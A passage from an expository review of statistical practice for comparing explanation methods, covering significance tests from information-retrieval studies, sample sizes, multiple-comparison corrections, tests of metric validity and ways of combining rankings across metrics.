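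3. To simulate equally good systems, give the second system the first one's distribution. To simulate a real gap, adjust the second distribution until its mean differs by a chosen amount.
4. Draw scores for 25, 50 or 100 new queries and run all five tests.

They repeated this for five metrics until they had more than 500 million p-values. With 50 queries and a 5% level, the t-test and the permutation test found a difference between equally good systems 5% of the time, as they should. The bootstrap did so 5.9% of the time. The Wilcoxon and sign tests generally produced too many false positives, and more queries made them worse.

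The tests usually missed small real differences. When the true gap in average precision was 0.01, the t-test on 50 queries found a significant difference in only 9.5% of cases. The t-test, permutation test and Wilcoxon test detected real differences at similar rates, the bootstrap slightly more often, and the sign test clearly less often.

A test can also find a real difference but favour the wrong system. At a true gap of 0.01, this happened in 0.69% of all comparisons, but in about 7% of the significant ones, which are mostly what readers of published results see. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for average scores and the permutation test for other statistics, and would drop the other three tests.

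Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They modelled the scores that a search engine gives to relevant and irrelevant documents for each query, then drew 1,000 documents at random to make a simulated ranked list. They drew two lists from the same model to simulate equally good systems, and raised the scores of relevant documents in one of the models to simulate a real difference.

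In these simulations the Wilcoxon test had about 5% false positives and the sign test had fewer. Both detected real differences more often than the t-test, permutation test and bootstrap. Parapar and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilcoxon or sign test.

The disagreement over false positives probably comes from how each team simulated equally good systems. Two lists drawn from one model are interchangeable, so a difference of +0.1 on a query is exactly as likely as −0.1. The Wilcoxon test requires this symmetry. In the other simulation the two systems have the same distribution of scores across queries, but the differences can still be lopsided, as in this invented example:

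| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Difference | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

Both systems get the same five scores, so their averages are equal, but A wins on four queries out of five. With queries in these proportions, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for 50 queries and below 0.01 for 100. The t-test gives a p-value of 1 in both cases. This difference would also explain why the Wilcoxon test got worse with more queries.

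Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, likewise attributes the Wilcoxon test's problems to its symmetry requirement. Many researchers choose the test because retrieval scores don't follow a normal distribution, but the t-test only needs the average to be roughly normal, which it usually is with enough queries. Urbano reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and attributes this choice partly to their vague or inconsistent descriptions of both tests.

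The sign test was among the best at detecting real differences in one simulation and the worst in the other. Symmetry doesn't explain this, and a likelier reason is how each team created those differences. Parapar and colleagues improved the model for every query by the same percentage, which tends to produce many consistent wins, and the sign test counts only wins.

For most comparisons of interpretability methods, the simulation by Urbano and colleagues seems more relevant because it simulates what would happen on new inputs. Drawing two lists from one model for the same query is more like running one attribution method twice with different seeds. Lopsided differences are also plausible in interpretability, for instance when a method is slightly better on most texts but sometimes ranks the planted word last. The paired t-test is therefore a sensible default for average scores, but *Testing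 the Tests*, a later study with another simulation method, describes the choice of test as controversial.

### Some metrics need more inputs

Buckley and Voorhees calculated how large the gap between two systems' scores had to be, on each of their three collections, for 95% confidence that one system was better. The table gives this gap as a share of the best system's score.

| Collection | Queries | Precision at 10 | Mean average precision | R-precision |
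|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 50 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| TREC-10 | 50 | 16.5% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| TREC-12 | 100 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 8.4% |

On TREC-8 and TREC-12, precision at 10 needed the largest gap because it uses much less of each list than average precision. If the required gap shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, precision at 10 would need about 88 queries on TREC-8 to match average precision with 50. On TREC-10, a noisier collection of web pages, the two metrics needed almost the same gap.

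Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. In *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, Buckley and Voorhees (2000) found that precision at 30 had about twice the average error rate of average precision. They considered 25 queries a minimum and 50 better, but advised anyone using precision at 10 to use many more than 50 or require a very large gap between scores. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) estimated how often a second set of queries of the same size would lead to a different conclusion, and found higher error rates than they had expected. *A few good topics* quotes much more demanding advice from Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen, who in 1976 thought fewer than 75 queries were of little use and 1,000 were sometimes necessary.

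These numbers differ partly because they answer different questions, since the right sample size depends on the gap that a researcher wants to detect. A standard approximation for the paired t-test is

n ≈ 7.85 × (s/d)²,

where d is the true gap, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and n gives an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. For the twelve-input example, with s at 0.076 and d at 0.04, this comes to about 28 inputs. To detect a gap of 0.01, the experimenters would need about 455.

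Urbano and colleagues report that differences in precision at 10 and reciprocal rank have two to four times the standard deviation of differences in the other metrics they tested. Detecting a gap of the same size therefore takes 4 to 16 times as many inputs. This overstates the disadvantage somewhat, because gaps between systems also tend to be larger on these coarser metrics. Still, an interpretability benchmark that checks only whether the top-ranked item is correct will probably need many more inputs than one that uses average precision.

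When labels are expensive, it may help to label fewer items per input and cover more inputs. Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *Power and Bias of Subset Pooling Strategies*, compared ways of spending the same judging effort on a TREC collection with 249 queries. Average precision detected differences better with shallow pools over many queries than with deep pools over fewer queries. This supported a suggestion by Sanderson and Zobel (2005) in *Information retrieval system evaluation*. Average precision also did better than precision at k at the same pool depth, so the gain didn't come from the number of queries alone.

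### Testing many methods at once

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one test. Seven methods form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

1 − 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.66.

With three metrics there would be 63 tests, and the chance of at least one false positive would rise to 96%. That figure assumes the tests are independent, but they aren't, because each method appears in six of the pairs and the metrics use the same lists. This usually makes the chance lower, though still far above 5%. If a researcher tries three replacement values and publishes the results for only one, the tests on the other two still count.

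The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 21 pairs, a p-value must be at most 0.0024 to count as significant. The Holm correction also keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but misses fewer real differences. The researcher sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. When a p-value exceeds its threshold, the researcher stops and treats it and all larger ones as non-significant.

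The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure makes a weaker promise, which is that on average no more than 5% of the reported findings are false. It compares the j-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × j/k and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Suppose a paper tests a new method against four rivals:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0125 (significant) | 0.0125 (significant) | 0.0125 (significant) |
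| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 (significant) | 0.0250 (significant) |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 (significant) |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | – | 0.0500 |

The new method beats one, two or three of its rivals, depending on the correction, and would also beat three without any correction. Researchers should therefore name their correction before they see the results, as they should name their metric.

Running fewer tests also helps. If the only question is whether a new method beats six existing ones, six tests are enough, and the smallest p-value only has to be 0.0083 or lower.

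*Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) compared these corrections on simulated groups of three, five and ten systems. Most produced fewer false findings than the 5% they allow, which suggests that they also miss real differences. Only the randomised Tukey test, a permutation test for groups, matched 5% throughout. It shuffles each query's scores among all the systems and compares every observed gap between systems with the largest gap in the shuffled data.

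Otero and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon test with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure because it found the most real differences and kept false findings near 5% with 50 queries. But they simulated equal systems by drawing repeatedly from one model, which makes the differences symmetric, so their simulation couldn't test the Wilcoxon test's main weakness, its handling of asymmetric differences. For comparing average scores when the differences may be asymmetric, the randomised Tukey test or t-tests with a Holm correction look safer.

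### A benchmark that reports its ties

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied such a correction to a comparison of 13 attribution methods, using 17 metrics and models that process documents such as forms, receipts and scanned letters. The four models and eight datasets gave 32 settings. For each metric, they ranked the methods by their average score within each setting, then averaged the ranks over all the settings.

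A Friedman test first checked whether the 13 methods differed at all. If they did, Wilcoxon tests with a Holm correction compared each of the 78 pairs. Critical difference diagrams show the results, placing each method on a line by its average rank. A horizontal bar joins methods that don't differ significantly. The bars can overlap, so a method may not differ significantly from one ranked above it or one ranked below it, even though those two differ significantly from each other.

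Many of the methods were statistically tied. On completeness, which checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output, KernelSHAP ranked above integrated gradients, but not significantly. On sparseness, most methods were tied even though their average ranks were far apart. Nearly all methods were tied on monotonicity and infidelity. Monotonicity gives only 0 or 1 and was almost always 0, so it could hardly separate the methods.

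Still, simple gradient methods ranked low on most metrics, while occlusion, raw attention and integrated gradients were the most consistently strong. Saifullah and colleagues advise caution in ranking one method above another and recommend testing on several datasets and models first.

Because the tests compare settings rather than single inputs, a significant result is some evidence about new datasets and models. If Saifullah and colleagues had pooled thousands of individual documents, many more gaps would probably have been significant, but the results would have applied only to these eight datasets and four models. The 32 settings are not independent, since every dataset appears four times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the diagrams show.

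A bar in such a diagram also doesn't prove that the methods it connects are equally good. The smallest of 78 p-values has to be below 0.00064 to pass the Holm correction. A separate test on question answering, with one dataset and four models, could never meet that threshold, because a Wilcoxon test on four differences can't give a p-value below 0.125.

### What a small p-value leaves open

With enough inputs, any nonzero difference between two methods' average scores becomes statistically significant, even one caused by a fault in the metric. More data makes the averages more precise but doesn't change what the metric measures. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the least relevant pixels first, their averages were so precise that the edge detector, which ignores the network, would very probably have scored significantly better than SHAP in a paired t-test.

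## Testing the metrics and combining their rankings

Researchers also need to test the metrics themselves, and they borrow two criteria from psychological testing. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, note that a metric must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability isn't enough. Ranking methods alphabetically, for instance, would give consistent results without measuring how good the methods are.

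A less obvious example is a metric that Fresz and colleagues took from work by Arias-Duart and co-workers. It arranges four photographs in a square, two of them from the class to be explained, and measures the share of a method's positive attribution that falls on those two. With ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, the ranking of methods was fairly consistent from one square to the next, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71. But Fresz and colleagues point out that a method could get a perfect score by putting all its attribution on a single pixel inside a correct photograph. If a method did this for every square, it would always rank first and make the metric look even more reliable, while revealing almost nothing about what the model had used.

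### Damaging an explanation on purpose

To test a metric's validity, experimenters need pairs of explanations where they already know which is better. Planted ground truth and Chanin's perfect SAE can both supply such pairs. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) create them for ordinary models by deliberately damaging explanations.

Selbæk and Hammer study models trained on tables of numbers, and turn each explanation into one curve per feature. The curve shows how much the feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction at each of its values. Two of the methods, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), produce these curves directly. SHAP and LIME give separate numbers for each prediction, so Selbæk and Hammer average those numbers over groups of similar feature values.

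They then damage the curves, either by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times the curve's own, or by shuffling the curve's heights among the feature values. They do this for four explanation methods on 13 datasets, with four kinds of model and 20 random splits of the data. The table gives the share of cases in which each metric scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, where guessing would give 0.5.

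| Metric | What earns a good score | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Attributions match the change in output when random sets of features are replaced | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Induced predictor (their own) | The curves, added up, reproduce the model's output on new data | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | Attributions change little when the input changes slightly | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
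| Infidelity | Attributions predict the response to small random changes | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | A few features get most of the attribution | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | A few features get most of the attribution | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Sparseness and complexity gave the damaged explanation the better score about two thirds of the time. The formula for complexity shows how this can happen:

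complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, and lower is better. If four features contribute equally, a correct explanation scores 1.39. A wrong one that gives 70% to one feature and 10% to each of the others scores 0.94, so it looks better. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that noise tends to inflate whichever feature it happens to favour, which concentrates the attribution. These metrics can still help someone choose the shorter of two accurate explanations, but a good score on them is no evidence of accuracy.

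Infidelity detects noise well, but it scored the shuffled version higher in about two thirds of cases. Selbæk and Hammer think it mostly tests the size of the attributions, which shuffling leaves unchanged. Their explanation would account for a result near 0.5 but not one as low as 0.347. They used only one setting for infidelity, so a different size of random change might give a different result.

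### What the damage test takes for granted

The test assumes that the intact explanation is better than the damaged one. This is reasonable if the intact explanation is fairly good, but adding noise to a bad explanation could improve it by luck. On average, the intact curves reproduced between 54% (LIME) and 80% (SHAP) of the variation in the models' output, while the shuffled curves did worse than always predicting the average. This supports the assumption, although it relies on Selbæk and Hammer's own metric. The assumption would have been least safe on a dataset they left out, where PDP's curves for one model did far worse than predicting the average.

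Their own metric could hardly fail to detect the noise in this test, because it measures squared error, and adding independent noise to a prediction raises its expected squared error by the variance of the noise. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that a test that damages curves favors metrics computed from curves, and they don't claim that theirs is the best. Their metric's average of 0.967 was slightly below the 0.980 for faithfulness correlation, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

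Max-sensitivity probably also passed for the wrong reason. Its result was about 0.96 at every level of damage, which would make sense if it detects only that a damaged curve is jagged. An explanation made of flat lines would get a perfect max-sensitivity score, whatever the model did. Failing the damage test is therefore stronger evidence against a metric than passing is in its favour. A useful extra test would swap the curves of two features, which makes the explanation wrong but leaves it smooth.

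Even a metric that passes can give different verdicts depending on how researchers apply it. When Selbæk and Hammer simply added up the curves, SHAP led LIME by 0.26. When they first fitted a multiplier to each curve, the lead shrank to 0.06, because LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but were too small. The ranking also depended on the data. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets but narrowly lost to it on all five artificial datasets with independent features.

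### When low agreement is not a fault

Researchers check reliability more often than validity, partly because they can do it without knowing the right answers. But they have to decide which kind of agreement to look for. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues compare two kinds of agreement in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which studies uncertainty attributions. These rank features by how much they contribute to a model's uncertainty. The researchers run a model many times with random parts switched off, explain each run, and score each feature by how much its attribution varies.

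Schiller and colleagues first check whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on different inputs, and then whether two methods get their good and bad scores on the same inputs. On wine quality data, one metric had an average Spearman correlation of 0.86 on the first check but only 0.06 on the second. They argue that a low figure on the second check need not mean the metric has failed, because methods that work differently can go wrong on different inputs. This seems right, since someone choosing a method needs the order of methods to stay the same, and it can do so even if each method has its own difficult inputs.

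Their advice on choosing metrics is less convincing. They recommend complexity, among other metrics, for comparing methods because it ranks them consistently. Selbæk and Hammer tested complexity on explanations of predictions, not of uncertainty, but the formula gives better scores to concentrated explanations in both cases. A ranking by complexity may therefore be consistent but wrong about which methods are more accurate.

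Schiller and colleagues also partially tested the metrics' validity. In theory, SHAP and LIME should score badly because both rely on random sampling, which adds variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty. Most of the eight metrics did give them worse scores on the wine data, but a metric of stability under small input changes gave SHAP the best score of all.

Two other metrics were meant to measure how well uncertainty carries over to the attributions. One checks whether a feature rises in the ranking after the experimenters push it far outside its usual range, and the other compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation. The two metrics' scores were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues take this as a sign that the metrics complement each other, but it could equally mean that one of them doesn't work. That possibility is hard to rule out because every method scored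 negative on the first metric when tested on handwritten digits.

### Three large comparisons from 2024

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, which scores 17 attribution methods with 20 metrics. LATEC covers images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points), with three datasets and three models for each data type.

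For each method, the study tested whether the metrics agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. On images, the metrics agreed more closely than random in a large majority of cases for three methods, including Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including DeepLIFT. An attention-based method for transformers ranked first on three of the eleven faithfulness metrics for images and 16th or 17th on another three.

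The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues doubt they are valid for large images. All three treat each pixel separately, so a scatter of isolated pixels can count as simpler than one compact patch, even though a person would usually find the patch simpler.

The order of methods was mostly similar across datasets and models within the same type of data, but changed a lot between types. For example, LIME had the worst average rank on the faithfulness metrics for images and narrowly the best for point clouds.

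In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (ECCV 2024), Duan, Li and colleagues found much less consistency. They compared eight methods on images by removing pixels and measuring the drop in accuracy. They used four datasets, six models and two removal orders, but did not train every model on every dataset, which left 26 test cases. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

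| What changed | Strongly correlated pairs of rankings |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Rankings barely changed between later checkpoints of the same training run, so the disagreements are probably not just random error. ROAD fills in removed pixels in a way meant to make rankings more consistent, but it produced no strong correlations in a smaller test.

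These results don't directly contradict LATEC. Klein and colleagues looked at rankings from many metrics and included methods that did very badly on images, which makes an ordering easier to reproduce. Duan and colleagues also set a strict threshold, since two fairly similar rankings of eight methods can have a correlation below 0.8. But someone choosing among a few good methods has little reason to expect their order to hold on a new model.

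In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) applied 14 metrics to attribution methods on eight image datasets, using 256 images from each. They found that results on one dataset often did not hold on another. By most metrics, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT, which needs much less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on most images by almost every metric.

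Even a basic pass-or-fail check gave different results on different datasets. The check randomises the model's parameters and tests whether the attributions change, as they should if the method depends on what the model learned. The attribution method XRAI passed on handwritten digits but failed on other datasets.

Most pairs of metrics had low correlations, but scores from the two removal orders were strongly correlated, so Gevaert and colleagues suggest using only one of them to save computation. That correlation doesn't justify dropping one if the aim is to rank methods, because they computed it across images for one method at a time. Two metrics can both give worse scores on the same difficult images but still rank the methods differently. Duan and colleagues compared the rankings of methods directly and found no strong correlation between those produced by the two removal orders.

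### Three ways to combine rankings

When metrics or test cases disagree, researchers can combine the results into one ranking. Averaging the raw scores works badly because metrics have different scales, so one with very large values can outweigh the rest. Klein and colleagues therefore rank the methods on each metric and average the ranks. They also report the standard deviation of each method's ranks, to distinguish a method that always ranks in the middle from one that sometimes ranks first and sometimes last.

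Adding weaker methods to a comparison can change which method has the best average rank. Suppose A beats B on two metrics and loses on a third. With only these two methods, A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Suppose we then add C and D, which rank below both A and B on the first two metrics but between them on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, and B's become 2, 2 and 1. B now has the better average rank, 1.67 to 2, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

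A majority comparison avoids this problem by looking at two methods at a time and asking which one wins on more metrics. A still beats B by two metrics to one, however many others take part. But majorities can go round in a circle:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | A | B | C |
| Metric 2 | B | C | A |
| Metric 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on metrics 1 and 3, B beats C on metrics 1 and 2, and C beats A on metrics 2 and 3. Each method loses to another by two metrics to one, so there is no majority winner. The methods also tie on average rank, at 2 each.

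Duan and colleagues propose Meta-Rank, which turns the pairwise results into a single score for each method. For any two methods, the scores should satisfy

score of A − score of B = ln(P/(1 − P)),

where P is the share of test cases in which A ranks above B. With eight methods there are 28 such equations and only eight scores, so the scores can usually satisfy them only approximately. If we treat the three metrics in the example as test cases, A should score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. No three numbers can do this, and the best compromise gives all three methods the same score. The formula also gives an infinite difference if one method wins every case, so whoever computes the scores needs to set some limit.

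Across the 26 test cases, the published leaderboard ranks gradient times input first, with a Meta-Rank score of 2.32, and integrated gradients second, with 2.07. By the formula, a difference of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of cases (14 or 15 out of 26), which is close to a tie.

### Combining metrics or choosing one

Combining rankings is easiest to justify when each metric has its own faults and nobody knows which one to trust. A method that does well on many metrics is then less likely to rank high because of a fault in one of them. Combining also makes it harder for authors to report only the metric on which their method wins.

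This argument assumes that the metrics make different mistakes. If we add a near-copy of metric 1 to the circular example, A wins with an average rank of 1.75, against 2 for B and 2.25 for C. A near-copy of metric 2 would make B win, and one of metric 3 would make C win. An author could therefore decide the result by choosing which kind of metric to include twice, and the final table would show only an average of four metrics.

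The LATEC results for images show that this can matter. Across the faithfulness and robustness metrics, Expected Gradients has a better average rank (about 5) than DeepLIFT SHAP (5.8). Adding the three complexity metrics puts DeepLIFT SHAP ahead, with an average rank of 6 against about 7, because Expected Gradients comes last on all three. Klein and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging each group of metrics separately. Giving each group of similar metrics a single vote would also reduce the effect, but someone would still have to decide how much a short explanation matters compared with an accurate one.

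Combining the rankings can't settle that decision, because the metrics measure different things. Sarpong and Commey stress that faithfulness, stability and plausibility are separate quantities, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Shanklin and colleagues argue that even faithfulness leaves three choices open: what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, and how to add up the results. In their view, even if a metric measures its target reliably, someone still has to justify the target.

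The alternative to combining rankings is to choose one metric for a stated use and report the others next to it. For example, a developer who will inspect five training examples could choose precision at 5. If the method that scores best on that metric does badly on a related one, the developer can look for the reason before relying on the method.

A verdict based on one main metric depends heavily on that metric's faults, so the metric should first pass a test with known answers, such as planted features or damaged explanations, on data similar to the real task. Averaging is still useful across settings that serve the same purpose, such as several equally defensible replacement colours.

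This approach is hardest to apply to a public benchmark, whose readers have different uses in mind. Its designers could publish a separate ranking for each use, along with the individual scores so that readers can apply their own weights. Many readers will still want a single leaderboard. If the designers publish one, they should state its weights and show whether removing one metric, or one group of similar metrics, changes the top method.
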